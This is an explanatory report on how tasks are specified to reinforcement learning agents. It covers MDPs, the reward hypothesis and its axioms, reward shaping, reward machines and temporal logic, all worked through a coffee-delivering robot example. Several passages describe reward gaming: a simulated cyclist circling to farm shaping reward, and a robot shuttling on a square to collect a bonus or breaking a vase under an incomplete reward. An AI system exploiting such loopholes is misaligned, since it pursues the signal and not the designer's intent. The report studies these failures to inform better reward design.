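# Task representations in reinforcement learning: reward functions, state spaces and their alternatives

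## What a reinforcement learning problem consists of, and where the task is stated

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent, a program that chooses actions, learns by trial and error. The agent acts on its surroundings, observes what follows and receives a number called the reward. Over many attempts, it changes its behaviour to collect more reward. Researchers trained the Go-playing program AlphaGo this way, and AI companies apply the same method to large language models.

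A designer has to give a reinforcement learning agent its purpose, usually by writing a reward function, a rule that fixes how much reward the agent receives for each event. Designers can also write a logical formula, give the agent a goal or an instruction, or let it infer the objective from human judgements. "Task representation" is a general name for all of these forms. The task itself is what the designer wants done, which can differ from what the representation conveys to the agent.

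### The loop and its formal model

The standard account comes from the chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes* in Sutton and Barto's textbook (2018). At each time step t, the agent receives a description of the situation, the state Sₜ, and chooses an action Aₜ. One step later it receives a reward Rₜ₊₁ and a new state Sₜ₊₁. Whatever the agent cannot change at will belongs to the environment, including a robot's own motors. The environment also includes the computation of the reward, which Sutton and Barto place outside the agent because it defines the task the agent faces.

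Diagrams of the loop therefore show the reward as an arrow from the environment, which can mislead. Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues (2020) point out in *Reward Machines* that artificial agents do not perceive reward in the world as they might perceive a wall. Somebody has to program the reward, even for a robot in a real building.

A Markov decision process (MDP) is the usual mathematical model of the loop. It has five parts:

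- a set of states, S;
- a set of actions, A;
- transition probabilities p(s′ | s, a), the chance of arriving in state s′ after taking action a in state s;
- a reward function r(s, a, s′), which assigns a number to each such step;
- a discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, which sets how much later rewards count.

A policy π(a | s) gives the probability of each action in each state. The agent's aim is to find a policy with a high expected return, where the return is the discounted sum of the rewards still to come:

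Gₜ = Rₜ₊₁ + γRₜ₊₂ + γ²Rₜ₊₃ + …

A reward that arrives k steps from now is thus multiplied by γᵏ⁻¹. With γ = 0 the agent considers only the next reward, and as γ approaches 1 it gives later rewards more weight. Discounting also keeps the sum finite when the process never ends. For example, a reward of 1 on every step forever adds up to 1/(1 − γ), or 10 when γ = 0.9.

The value of a state is the return to expect from it under a given policy:

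vπ(s) = E[Gₜ | Sₜ = s, following π]

Because Gₜ = Rₜ₊₁ + γGₜ₊₁, the value of a state equals the expected next reward plus γ times the expected value of the next state. Many learning algorithms use this relation, called the Bellman equation. They update the value estimate for one state using the estimate for the next, so the agent can learn from each step without waiting for all the later rewards.

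### A robot, a coffee and a vase

The example used throughout this report adapts the office grid of Toro Icarte and colleagues, in which an agent picks up coffee, delivers it to an office and breaks any decoration it steps on. In this version, a robot moves one square at a time in four directions. It picks up coffee when it enters the coffee machine's square and delivers it when it enters the desk's square, which ends the episode. A vase stands on another square and breaks if the robot enters that square. The designer wants the robot to deliver the coffee without breaking the vase.

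The two relevant routes both pass the coffee machine. The short route crosses the vase's square on step 4 and reaches the desk on step 8. The safe route goes around the vase and reaches the desk on step 12.

Suppose the designer writes the obvious reward, 1 for delivering the coffee and 0 for everything else, with γ = 0.9. The short route returns 0.9⁷, about 0.478, and the safe route 0.9¹¹, about 0.314, so a robot that learns perfectly will take the short route and break the vase. The fault is in the reward rather than the learning, because the reward omits the half of the task that concerns the vase. The discount factor also contributes. With γ = 1, both routes would return 1 and the reward would favour neither. The choice of γ is therefore part of the statement of the task, although designers often treat it as a technical setting.

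### What the state has to contain

The word "Markov" in the model's name refers to the assumption that states have the Markov property, which means that the probabilities of the next state and reward depend only on the present state and action. Sutton and Barto describe this as a restriction on the state and not on the process, meaning that the state must include everything about the past that makes a difference to the future.

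A designer can easily violate the Markov assumption, for example by rewarding a robot for delivering coffee when the state contains only the robot's position. Suppose the robot steps onto the desk's square from the square next to it. It should receive 1 if it passed the coffee machine earlier and 0 if it did not. The state, action and next state are identical in the two cases, so no function r(s, a, s′) can return both numbers. If the designer instead rewarded every arrival at the desk, the best policy would be to go straight there without coffee.

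The policy can have the same problem. In *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments*, Parac, Nodari and colleagues (2026) describe a coffee task on a 12 by 9 grid. The agent starts at square (4, 6), steps left to the coffee machine at (3, 6), steps back to (4, 6), and then goes down two squares to the office. The right action at (4, 6) is therefore "left" on the first visit and "down" on the second. A policy that depends only on position has to treat both visits alike, so at best it chooses randomly between the two actions and wastes steps.

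Both faults are fixed if the state also records whether the robot is carrying coffee. The 108 positions then become 216 states, the two arrivals at the desk become different transitions, and the two visits to (4, 6) become visits to different states. If the designer also wants to penalise breaking the vase, the state must record whether the vase is whole, which doubles the number of states to 432. Without that record, the reward function would have to treat the step that breaks the vase the same as a later walk over the pieces. Each addition lets the reward depend on more information but gives the agent more to learn, so the designer has to choose the reward and the state space together.

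Two common places for the missing fact are the observation and a separate memory. *Sample-efficient Neuro-symbolic Proximal Policy Optimization* (2026) uses a version of the office grid in which the observation covers the robot's position and whether it holds coffee or mail. Parac and colleagues leave the observation as bare position and add a memory of progress in the form of a reward machine (a small automaton that advances when certain events occur and issues the rewards). The reward is then Markov again over pairs of position and memory. In the version with the richer observation, the reward also shrinks with the number of steps taken, but the step count is not among the observation's listed features, so strictly speaking the agent also needs a step counter.

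Sometimes the fact exists in the world but the agent cannot sense it. The robot may have no sensor in its gripper. The model for such cases is the partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), which keeps the states of an MDP but shows the agent only an observation oₜ, drawn from a distribution that depends on the hidden state. The agent then does better to act on its history,

hₜ = (o₁, a₁, …, oₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁, oₜ),

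or on some summary of it. A robot that remembers visiting the coffee machine can work out that it is carrying coffee.

Current work on language models relies heavily on this model. *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2025) describes the older practice of training on human preferences as a single-step MDP, in which the prompt is the only state, the whole response is the action, and the episode then ends. For agents that search the web or call other programs over many turns, it uses a POMDP. *Autoregressive Diffusion World Models for Off-Policy Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) also uses a POMDP, and its agent chooses each action based on its history. *Stabilizing On-Policy Targeted Guidance in Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) instead defines the state as the full sequence of past observations and actions, which guarantees the Markov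 property. But a complete history almost never recurs, so the agent has to generalise from similar histories.

### What the task is, and which signal conveys it

In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) separate two questions that the MDP combines. They imagine a designer, Alice, who has a task in mind for a learning agent, Bob. The first question is what kind of thing the task is, and the second is which learning signal can convey it to Bob. Abel and colleagues treat reward as an answer only to the second question. Alice may think of her task in any terms she likes, including terms that Bob could not represent.

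A task is usually defined as a goal or a best policy. Abel and colleagues consider these definitions too limited. On a small grid with a goal square and a fire, "reach the goal as quickly as possible" picks out the best behaviour but does not distinguish walking into the fire from standing still at the start. They propose defining a task instead as a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies, or a ranking of trajectories (particular courses of events). The rankings may be partial, so Alice does not have to compare every pair.

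For example, telling the coffee robot to "fetch the coffee and leave the vase whole" names the best outcome but doesn't specify whether coffee with a broken vase is better or worse than no coffee with the vase intact. Once a designer assigns numbers to the delivery and the breakage, her choice determines how those two outcomes compare, even if she never considered the question.

The designer and the agent may also see different things. In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling and colleagues (2022) give the designer a separate stream of observations, which can contain more than the agent's. The designer of the coffee robot can see the broken pieces on the floor even if the robot senses only its position.

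Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, restate the distinction in terms borrowed from linguistics. A reward function is syntax, a string of numbers with rules for adding them up, and its meaning is a preference over behaviour. A reward of 7 means nothing on its own. If the designer of the coffee robot set the reward for a delivery to 10 instead of 1, every return would be ten times larger but the ranking of policies would not change, so the two reward functions have the same meaning. One therefore cannot judge a reward function by its numbers alone, without working out how it ranks behaviours in a given environment and with a given discount factor.

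### Stating the task and guiding the learner

Abel and colleagues describe reward both as a definition of the task and as the "bread crumbs" that help an agent learn it efficiently, a distinction they credit to earlier work by Sorg. The coffee robot needs this help because it moves at random at first and receives no reward until it happens to visit the machine and then the desk. *Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2025) explains that an agent that receives no reward signal has nothing to learn from and keeps acting at random. It proposes that a teacher replace the original reward with a more informative one.

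Sutton and Barto argue that the reward should convey what the designer wants achieved, not how to achieve it. A chess program rewarded for taking pieces may learn to take them even when this loses the game. They would put advice about method elsewhere, such as in the agent's initial policy.

A well-known example of their worry dates from 1998, when Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded a simulated cyclist for driving towards a goal but did not penalise it for driving away. The agent rode in circles of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point. Ng, Harada and Russell explained such failures a year later in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, and Klassen (2016), in lecture slides on that paper, illustrates the cyclist's problem with simple arithmetic. Every move gives a reward of −1 and reaching the goal gives 100, without discounting. If each move in the right direction gives an extra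 3, a move forward yields 2 and a move back yields −1, so each round trip adds 1. With enough round trips, the cyclist can collect more than the 100 it would get for reaching the goal.

The cure is to charge for retreat exactly what one pays for advance. The designer assigns each state s a number Φ(s), its potential, and adds to the ordinary reward

F(s, a, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

With potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9 along the road, a move forward gains 3 and a move back loses 3, so going in a circle earns nothing beyond the penalties for the moves. Along any path, the added terms cancel except for the potentials at its two ends. The value of every action available in a state s falls by the same amount, Φ(s), so the best action stays the best. Ng, Harada and Russell proved that added rewards of this form never change which policies are optimal. They also proved that any other kind of added reward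 can change them, unless the designer knows more about the environment.

The guarantee concerns the best policy, which an agent with limited time may never reach. In *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009) examined what helps an agent before it gets that far. They separated the measure of success, which they call fitness, from the reward the agent learns from. Their agent lived for 75,000 steps on a 6-by-6 grid with food in one corner and water in another. Fitness counted only the steps on which the agent was not hungry, but a thirsty agent could not eat. They tried 3,240 reward functions. Many produced higher fitness than any based on hunger alone, and all of those better functions penalised thirst, even though fitness did not count it. Fitness was highest when the reward for being hungry and thirsty was 0.04 lower than the reward for being only hungry. Rewards that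 made relief from thirst too attractive kept the agent away from the food. The experiment shows that the most useful reward can differ from the measure of success, although such an exhaustive search is feasible only where the designer can compute that measure and run thousands of lifetimes.

*RDA* (2026) builds on that formulation and gives each element its own place. The designer has an instruction I and a score S for how well a policy's behaviour matches it. A learning algorithm L turns an environment E and a reward function R into a policy. Good reward design means finding the R that maximises

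S(L(E, R), I).

I and S specify the task, R is the signal, and the learning algorithm connects the two. A reward function that works well with one algorithm may therefore work badly with another.

In practice, one formula is often used both to state the task and to advise the agent. Zhang and colleagues define a language-model agent's reward as one amount for completing the task, another for progress at a single step, and zero otherwise. The agent receives only the resulting number, without a label showing whether it comes from the part that states the task or the part that gives advice.

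### The views, and what divides them

Researchers disagree about the form in which a designer should state a task. The main positions are these:

- One number per step can state any goal, a claim known as the reward hypothesis.
- Tasks that involve order, memory or prohibitions need a richer language than reward, such as temporal logic or reward machines.
- A task is a goal or an instruction that the agent receives as an extra input, so that one policy can serve for many tasks.
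- A task is a vector, a short list of numbers that the agent combines with predictions it has already learned.
- The choice of states, actions and model does much of the work that people credit to the reward, for instance through state abstraction, which treats several detailed states as one.
- Designers should not write the objective by hand at all, and the agent should learn it from human judgement.

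These views differ on four questions. Which preferences over behaviour can each form express? Can designers use that form to state what they mean? Does an agent trained on the result pursue the task, or something that only coincided with the task during training? How much of what the agent has learned carries over when the task changes?

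## The view that one number per step can state any goal

Most reinforcement learning research assumes the reward hypothesis. Richard Sutton wrote in 2004 that "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" amounts to maximising the expected cumulative sum of a single number that the agent receives. A designer can give a chess program 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw, or give a robot in a maze −1 for every step until it gets out. According to the hypothesis, every goal can be expressed with rewards like these, including goals that nobody would naturally describe in numbers.

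The best-known supporters of this view have sometimes been cautious about it. In slides for *Reinforcement Learning*, Sutton and Barto ask whether a single number is an adequate notion of a goal and answer "maybe not, but it is surprisingly flexible". *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan, 2024) lists the view as one of three dogmas that have shaped the field.

*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* explains why the hypothesis matters by pairing it with John McCarthy's definition of intelligence as "the computational part of the ability to achieve goals in the world". If both are right, every goal amounts to maximising a reward, and solving reinforcement learning would be enough to build artificial intelligence.

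### The stronger claim that reward is enough for intelligence

*Reward is enough* (Silver, Singh, Precup and Sutton, 2021) proposes a different hypothesis, that the abilities we associate with intelligence, such as perception, language and planning, arise as by-products of maximising a reward in a rich environment. For example, a squirrel that minimises its hunger has to recognise nuts, remember where it buried them and mislead rivals about the location. The choice of reward may hardly matter. An agent that received a reward of 1 for each round pebble it collected might have to understand tides, use vehicles and persuade people to help.

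Silver and colleagues' main example is AlphaZero, which learned Go from a reward of 1 for winning, −1 for losing and 0 for every move before the end. It developed openings, local tactics and a sense of the whole board without a separate objective for each. The researchers call their view a conjecture and do not guarantee how fast such learning would be in richer settings.

The reward hypothesis is about which goals a designer can state, while *Reward is enough*, by Silver and colleagues, is about which abilities an agent acquires in pursuing a goal. Either claim could be true without the other. For example, an agent that became highly intelligent by learning to collect pebbles would support *Reward is enough*, but it would not help a designer who wanted coffee. The rest of this section is about stating goals.

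### From preferences to rewards

Bowling and colleagues set out to find exactly which goals satisfy the reward hypothesis. They start from preferences and ask when a reward can reproduce them.

The environment and the agent may both behave randomly, so a policy produces a probability distribution over finite histories of observations and actions. The designer's preferences must therefore cover distributions. A ≿ B means that she finds distribution A at least as good as B, and A ∼ B means that she is indifferent. She prefers one policy to another if, for every history length from some point onwards, she prefers the distribution it produces. Her goal does not depend on the environment, which only limits the histories that can occur.

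On the other side are a reward r(x) and a discount γ(x) for each step x, where a step is one observation and one action. The value of a policy is the expectation of

r(x₁) + γ(x₁)r(x₂) + γ(x₁)γ(x₂)r(x₃) + …

If the discount γ can vary by step, one formula covers several common set-ups. A constant γ below 1 gives ordinary discounting, and a γ of 0 on the last step ends an episode.

The first four conditions on the designer's preferences come from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's theory of rational choice:

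- **Completeness.** For any A and B, she prefers one or is indifferent between them.
- **Transitivity.** If A ≿ B and B ≿ C, then A ≿ C.
- **Independence.** A ≿ B exactly when pA + (1 − p)C ≿ pB + (1 − p)C, for any C and any probability p strictly between 0 and 1. If she prefers the safe route to the short one, she still does when a coin toss decides whether the robot runs at all.
- **Continuity.** If A ≿ B ≿ C, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B. For example, there are odds at which she would accept a gamble between prompt coffee and a broken vase in place of late coffee for certain.

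Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that preferences satisfy these four axioms exactly when some utility function u gives each history a number and the designer always prefers the higher expected utility. From there a reward is easy to define. Pay the agent, after each step, the amount by which that step raised the utility of the history so far:

r(x; h) = u(h followed by x) − u(h)

These rewards add up to the utility of the whole history, apart from a constant. But each reward depends on everything that has happened so far, so computing it may require a complete memory. Ensuring that the reward is Markov requires one more axiom.

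### The fifth axiom

Let x·A stand for the step x followed by a history drawn from A. The fifth axiom, temporal γ-indifference, requires a number γ(x) between 0 and 1 for each step x such that, for all A and B,

[1/(1 + γ(x))] (x·A) + [γ(x)/(1 + γ(x))] B ∼ [1/(1 + γ(x))] (x·B) + [γ(x)/(1 + γ(x))] A

The fractions are probabilities, so each side is a gamble. In terms of utility, the formula becomes simpler:

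u(x·A) − u(x·B) = γ(x)[u(A) − u(B)]

Adding the same step x before two futures multiplies the difference in their value by a factor γ(x), which depends only on that step. When γ(x) = 1 and the two futures are equally likely, the designer does not care which one the extra step delays.

The coffee robot violates this axiom if the histories record only its position. Let A be "walk to the desk", B be "stay put" and x be "visit the coffee machine". Without the visit, neither A nor B delivers coffee, so u(A) − u(B) = 0 and the right side is 0 for every γ(x). But x·A delivers coffee and x·B does not, so the left side is positive. If the observations also record whether the robot is carrying coffee, walking to the desk with coffee can have a different value from walking there without it, and the two sides can be equal.

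The theorem is that preferences satisfy all five axioms exactly when there are a Markov reward r and a step-dependent discount γ for which

u(x·h) = r(x) + γ(x)u(h)

and expected utility reproduces the preferences. Most of the proof fits in a few lines. Set the utility of the empty history to 0 and define r(x) as the utility of the single step x. Then put a history h for A and the empty history for B in the previous equation. The result is u(x·h) − r(x) = γ(x)u(h), which is the equation in the theorem. Conversely, if that equation holds, subtracting the version for B from the version for A cancels r(x) and gives back the fifth axiom.

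The preferences determine γ, and they determine r up to a positive scale factor. The discount is therefore part of the goal, as the earlier example of the two coffee routes suggested. Designers usually choose one constant γ for every step, which limits them to fewer goals than the theorem allows.

Bowling and colleagues also give an algorithm that recovers both functions from the preferences. It sorts single steps and pairs of identical steps, finds the odds at which the designer would exchange each for a gamble between the best and the worst, and calculates utilities from those odds. The discount is then γ(x) = u(x·x)/u(x) − 1. This formula fails for steps with a utility of 0, such as most of the coffee robot's moves. For those, the designer would have to put the step before another history whose utility isn't 0.

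The same theorem holds when the designer observes more than the agent does. She then computes the rewards from her own observations and sends them to the agent already discounted. However, the agent would have trouble predicting a penalty for something it cannot sense.

### What the objections deny

Anyone who rejects the reward hypothesis in this form must reject one of the axioms or one of the assumptions that connect preferences to policies. For example, someone who thinks that justice and mercy are incomparable rejects the completeness axiom, because not ranking two things is different from ranking them equally.

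Psychologists have shown that people's choices often violate von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms. Bowling and colleagues reply that stating a goal is separate from pursuing it well. This reply answers some cases better than others. They mention people who would rather have $110 in 101 days than $100 in 100 days, but who after 100 days would take the $100 at once rather than wait another day for $110. If the goal itself has this pattern, it violates the fifth axiom, because adding the same delay before both outcomes reverses which one is preferred. A designer would have to decide which preference the agent should serve.

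A more common complaint is that one number cannot represent several objectives. Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2022) made it in *Scalar reward is not enough*, a reply to Silver and colleagues. Bowling and colleagues consider a self-driving taxi that should balance safety, punctuality and energy use. If the designer is willing to set rates of exchange between these objectives, she breaks no axiom and can use a weighted sum as the reward. Problems arise when she refuses to set a rate, for example by insisting that safety come first however small the gain, which violates the continuity axiom.

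Limits are another way to avoid setting a rate. A designer might want coffee as quickly as possible, provided that the robot breaks the vase in no more than half of its runs. Always taking the safe route (A) is then better than always taking the short route (B), because B breaks the vase every time. If safe runs replace half the runs in each plan, A doesn't change, but B now breaks the vase in exactly half of its runs, which is allowed, and it is faster than A. The designer therefore prefers the second plan, which violates independence. Continuity fails as well. The half-and-half plan is better than the all-safe plan, but mixing in even a few more short runs exceeds the limit and makes it worse than the all-safe plan, so no such mixture is exactly as good as the all-safe plan.

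Bowling and colleagues defend independence with a weaker principle that they find much harder to reject: what counts as good behaviour after some history should not depend on pasts that did not happen. Under a limit on breakages, whether the robot may break the vase today depends on how often it would have broken it in other runs. That dependence is awkward for a single decision. But designers and regulators do set acceptable failure rates, and they may care about the rate itself. The theorem does not rule out such preferences, but it shows that no reward of this form can represent them in general.

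Risk is more complicated. In one of Bowling and colleagues' examples, an agent receives 0 or 1 at random and then chooses between a further 0 and a further 1. If the designer dislikes variation enough, the agent should choose the opposite of what it received, making the total always 1, so it has to remember the first number. Bowling and colleagues trace the failure to the fifth axiom and fix it by adding that number to the state, which lets a Markov reward produce the desired choice. However, a penalty on variance also violates independence when it is used to rank all distributions. A certain 0 and a certain 2 each have no variance, but an even gamble between them does.

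A richer state, with extra memory, can repair a violation of the fifth axiom but not of the first four, because preferences that violate any of those have no utility function for the rewards to add up to. Some of the tasks for which Abel and colleagues proved that no Markov reward exists violate only the fifth axiom, so a richer state can help with them.

### Why a Markov reward is convenient

As Abel and Ho observe, the popularity of rewards owes less to what they can express than to how easily algorithms can use them. Markov rewards permit dynamic programming, which solves a long problem by solving many one-step problems. The value of acting as well as possible from state s is

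v(s) = maxₐ Σ p(s′ | s, a)[r(s, a, s′) + γv(s′)]

where the sum runs over the possible next states. An algorithm starts with a value of 0 for every state and applies this equation repeatedly. On the coffee grid, the square next to the desk acquires a value of 1 for a robot with coffee, the squares one move further away get 0.9, and so on back to the start.

Storing one value per state saves a lot of computation. The version of the grid with 432 states and four actions has 4⁴³² (about 10²⁶⁰) policies that choose one action in each state. One pass over the table considers only 1,728 state-action pairs, and on an open grid of that size every value settles within a few dozen passes. If the reward could depend on the whole history, one value per state would not be enough. The algorithm might need a separate value for each history, and there are more than 16 million possible sequences of just 12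 actions.

In Bowling and colleagues' theorem, the value of a course of events is also the reward for its first step plus the discounted value of the rest. The fifth axiom therefore makes it possible to plan backwards from the end. It also lets learning algorithms update their estimate for a state without knowing how the agent got there.

Scalar rewards can also come from different sources. Silver and colleagues point out that a person can supply them, through a rating or a thumbs-up, even for a goal she can only recognise when she sees it.

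### When two rewards state the same task

Multiplying all rewards by the same positive number doesn't change which behavior is best, as the earlier change from 1 to 10 showed, but adding the same number to every reward can. If the designer adds 0.2 to every step of the coffee task, with γ = 0.9, the short route returns 1.617 and the safe route 1.749, but wandering forever returns 0.2/(1 − 0.9) = 2, so a robot that maximizes return will never deliver the coffee.

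Potential-based shaping, which adds F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to each reward, is a larger family of harmless changes. Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave (2022), in *Calculus on MDPs*, give the amount left over after T steps, once the potentials in between have cancelled:

γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

If the potentials are bounded, the first term approaches zero over an infinite run. This leaves only −Φ(s₀), which the agent cannot influence because it does not choose its starting state. All policies gain or lose the same amount, so their full ranking stays the same.

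Suppose the designer wants to encourage the robot to fetch the coffee and gives a potential of 0.2 to every state in which the robot is carrying it, and 0 to all other states. Picking up the coffee then adds 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18 to the reward, each further step with the coffee subtracts 0.02, and delivering it subtracts 0.2. After discounting, these changes add up to 0 whether the robot picks up the coffee on step 2 and delivers it on step 8 or carries it around forever. They give the robot an early sign that fetching coffee is useful without changing which behaviour is best.

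In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) require the potential to be 0 in any state that ends the episode. For the wandering robot, adding 0.2 to every step is the same as shaping with a potential of −2 everywhere, which would be harmless if the task never ended. But the episode can end, so the potential has to rise to 0 on the last step, which makes the extra reward for that step 2 instead of 0.2. This correction makes both routes and endless wandering gain exactly 2.

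Other bonuses do not cancel out in this way. Suppose the designer instead gives a bonus of 0.2 each time the robot enters the coffee machine's square, and the robot first gets there on step 2. From that point, taking the short route to the desk is worth 0.9⁵, about 0.590. Stepping off the square and back on forever is worth 0.2 × (0.9 + 0.9³ + 0.9⁵ + …), about 0.947. The robot therefore shuttles back and forth, much like the cyclist that rides in circles in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*.

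Jenner and colleagues explain this by analogy with physics. Lifting a weight and returning it to its starting point takes no net work against gravity, because gravity comes from a potential. A bonus with a potential behaves similarly, after allowing for discounting, while any other bonus adds more reward on some endless path than on another from the same start. For some reward and some environment, that difference can change the agent's choice. Ng, Harada and Russell's result on other bonuses left an exception for designers who know more about the environment. Jenner and colleagues show that knowing that certain moves are impossible is not enough for that exception if the agent might be able to control which of the remaining moves occurs. Knowing that the robot moves only one square at a time therefore does not justify using other bonuses.

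Skalse and colleagues describe another kind of equivalence, which does depend on knowing the environment. If a certain action breaks the vase one time in ten, a penalty of 1 for each breakage gives the same expected reward as a penalty of 0.1 for each such action. The two rewards rank policies identically until somebody moves the vase to a sturdier table. The action then breaks the vase less often, and only the penalty for breakages still matches the damage.

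Potential shaping preserves the ranking of policies that start from the same state and run to the end. This is consistent with Bowling and colleagues' result that preferences fix the reward up to scale. Their theorem covers preferences over all finite histories, including one that breaks off while the robot is still holding the coffee, and shaping changes how such partial histories rank. Whether two rewards state the same task therefore depends on which comparisons belong to the task.

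### Setting the price of the vase

The obvious reward for the coffee robot, 1 on delivery, made the short route best. The designer can now add a penalty c for breaking the vase. With γ = 0.9, a breakage on step 4 and delivery on step 8, the short route returns

0.9⁷ − 0.9³c ≈ 0.478 − 0.729c

The safe route, which delivers on step 12, still returns 0.9¹¹, about 0.314. It is better only if 0.729c exceeds the difference of about 0.164, so the penalty c must be more than about 0.226.

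That figure is the penalty at which the designer would consider breaking the vase as bad as a four-step delay, and it depends on the lengths of the routes and the discount factor. If the safe route took 20 steps, the penalty would have to exceed about 0.471. With γ = 0.99 and the original routes, about 0.038 would be enough, because delay reduces the value of the reward less. A designer who copies a penalty from one building to another may therefore get a different choice of route even if she cares just as much about the vase.

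The penalty also determines whether coffee with a broken vase is better than no coffee. The short route has a positive return if c is below 0.656. If the safe route is blocked, a robot with a penalty of 0.5 will break the vase to deliver the coffee, while one with a penalty of 0.7 will leave the coffee undelivered. Both would take the safe route when it is open, so an observer could not tell them apart in that case.

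Finally, the designer's choice of penalty determines how much risk the robot will accept. Suppose the robot only sometimes breaks the vase when it takes the short route. With a penalty of 0.3, it will take that route if the chance of a breakage is below about 75%. Raising the penalty to 3 lowers the acceptable chance to about 7.5%, and no finite penalty lowers it to zero.

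## The view that tasks need a richer language than reward

With a plain reward function, the designer of the coffee robot had to turn her wish about the vase into a number, and the right number depended on the lengths of the routes, the discount factor and the chance of a breakage. Some researchers think she should be able to write down the wish itself. Many tasks involve order (coffee first, then the desk), prohibition (never break the vase), priority (safety before speed) or risk (at most one breakage in a hundred runs). They argue that task descriptions are easier to write, check and combine in a language that has words for these.

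*On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives* (Yang, Littman and Carbin, 2021) writes three standard control problems in linear temporal logic, using two or three symbols each: a pole always stays up, a car eventually reaches its goal, and a pendulum eventually stays up for good. Anyone can check whether a run met one of these conditions without knowing the discount factor. *Beyond Fixed Tasks* (Furelos-Blanco, Pert and colleagues, 2025) states that formal languages, unlike English, have an unambiguous meaning and allow precise tracking of progress.

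Tasks are hard to combine when they are expressed as rewards. If fetching coffee and fetching mail each give a reward of 1, the sum also rewards doing only one of them, while "coffee and mail" requires both. Combining learned behaviours doesn't work either. Abel and Ho imagine a rat that can reach a big cheese by way of a small blue one or a small pink one. Averaging the two paths takes the rat straight to the big cheese without reaching either small one.

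### Reward machines

A reward machine, which Toro Icarte and colleagues introduced, is a finite automaton that reads events and issues rewards. The events are sets of propositions, statements such as "the robot is on the desk's square" that are true or false at each step. Given a set P of propositions, the machine is a tuple ⟨U, u₀, F, δᵤ, δᵣ⟩:

- U is a finite set of machine states, and u₀ is the one it starts in;
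- F is a set of terminal states, which end the episode;
- δᵤ gives the next machine state, based on the current one and the propositions that are true;
- δᵣ gives the reward. In a simple reward machine it is a number that depends on the machine state and the true propositions. In the general version, each machine state has a whole reward function r(s, a, s′) of its own.

A labelling function L(s, a, s′) connects the machine to the environment. For each transition, it returns the set of propositions that are true afterwards.

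The coffee task needs three propositions (coffee, desk and vase), each true when the robot enters that square. It also needs two machine states besides the terminal one, u₀ for when the robot has no coffee and u₁ for when it has some.

```
start ──▶ u₀ ── coffee ──▶ u₁ ── desk ──▶ end (reward 1)
          │                │
         vase             vase
          ▼                ▼
         end              end             (reward 0)
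```

| Machine state | True propositions | Next state | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| u₀ | vase | end | 0 |
| u₀ | coffee, not vase | u₁ | 0 |
| u₀ | neither coffee nor vase | u₀ | 0 |
| u₁ | vase | end | 0 |
| u₁ | desk, not vase | end | 1 |
| u₁ | neither desk nor vase | u₁ | 0 |

On the short route, the machine moves to u₁ on step 2 and ends the episode on step 4, so the return is 0. The safe route still returns 0.9¹¹, about 0.314. The robot therefore learns to take the safe route, although the designer has not assigned a numerical value to the vase.

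The reward is Markov over pairs (s, u) of position and machine state. The transition probabilities for such pairs are

p′((s′, u′) | (s, u), a) = p(s′ | s, a) if u′ = δᵤ(u, L(s, a, s′)), and 0 otherwise.

This product of the environment and the machine is an ordinary MDP, so any standard algorithm can learn a policy for it. On the 12 by 9 grid it has 216 non-terminal states, half as many as the version that penalizes breaking the vase. Here, breaking the vase ends the episode, so the non-terminal states don't need to include whether it is broken.

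The agent can also use the reward machine's rules to learn faster. Suppose the robot reaches the desk without coffee. An ordinary learner finds out only that this step earns nothing in u₀. Toro Icarte and colleagues' method of counterfactual experiences also computes what the same step would have earned in u₁, which is 1, and the agent learns from that too. When the robot first finds coffee, it already knows something about the way to the desk. Combined with Q-learning, which estimates a value for each action in each state, the method still converges to an optimal policy if the agent keeps trying every action in every state. Another of their methods learns a separate policy for each transition of the reward machine and lacks this guarantee. Under its policy for fetching coffee, the robot goes to the nearest coffee machine, even when a different one would make the whole trip shorter.

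A reward machine with one state can express any Markov reward. With more states, it can distinguish any histories that a finite set of regular expressions can separate, so it can express tasks with sequences, loops and conditions. It cannot count without limit, so although it can reward the tenth delivery, it cannot give a reward equal to the number of deliveries so far.

The machine does not remove every trade-off either. Suppose the short route breaks the vase only with probability q. Its expected return is then 0.478(1 − q), which exceeds 0.314 when q is below about 34%, so the robot accepts up to that risk of breaking the vase to save four steps. If the safe route is blocked and the short one always breaks the vase, breaking it and staying put both return 0, so the robot has no reason to spare it. The designer can add a penalty to the vase transitions, but this again requires her to choose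 numbers.

Alinejad, Velasquez and colleagues (2025), in *RLAF*, make this criticism of reward machines and use an automaton only to rank runs. In one version, a run scores higher for completing more subgoals in the right order and, to a much smaller extent, for ending closer to the next one. A learner then fits a reward function to the rankings. The scores need only put runs in the right order, which is easier than setting exact rewards. Somebody still has to decide what the right order is, such as whether getting coffee but breaking a vase ranks above getting no coffee.

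### Linear temporal logic

Linear temporal logic (LTL) describes infinite sequences of events. Engineers first used it to verify computer systems. Its formulas combine propositions with "not" (¬), "and" (∧), "or" (∨) and four temporal operators:

- X φ, next: φ is true at the next step;
- G φ, always: φ is true from now on;
- F φ, eventually: φ is true now or at some later step;
- ψ U φ, until: φ eventually becomes true, and ψ stays true until then.

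The coffee task becomes

F(coffee ∧ F desk) ∧ G ¬vase

In words, the robot at some point reaches the coffee machine and after that the desk, and it never enters the vase's square. This is slightly stricter than the reward machine, which stops watching once the robot has delivered the coffee. The exact counterpart of the machine is

¬vase U (coffee ∧ (¬vase U desk))

which forbids breaking the vase only until the delivery.

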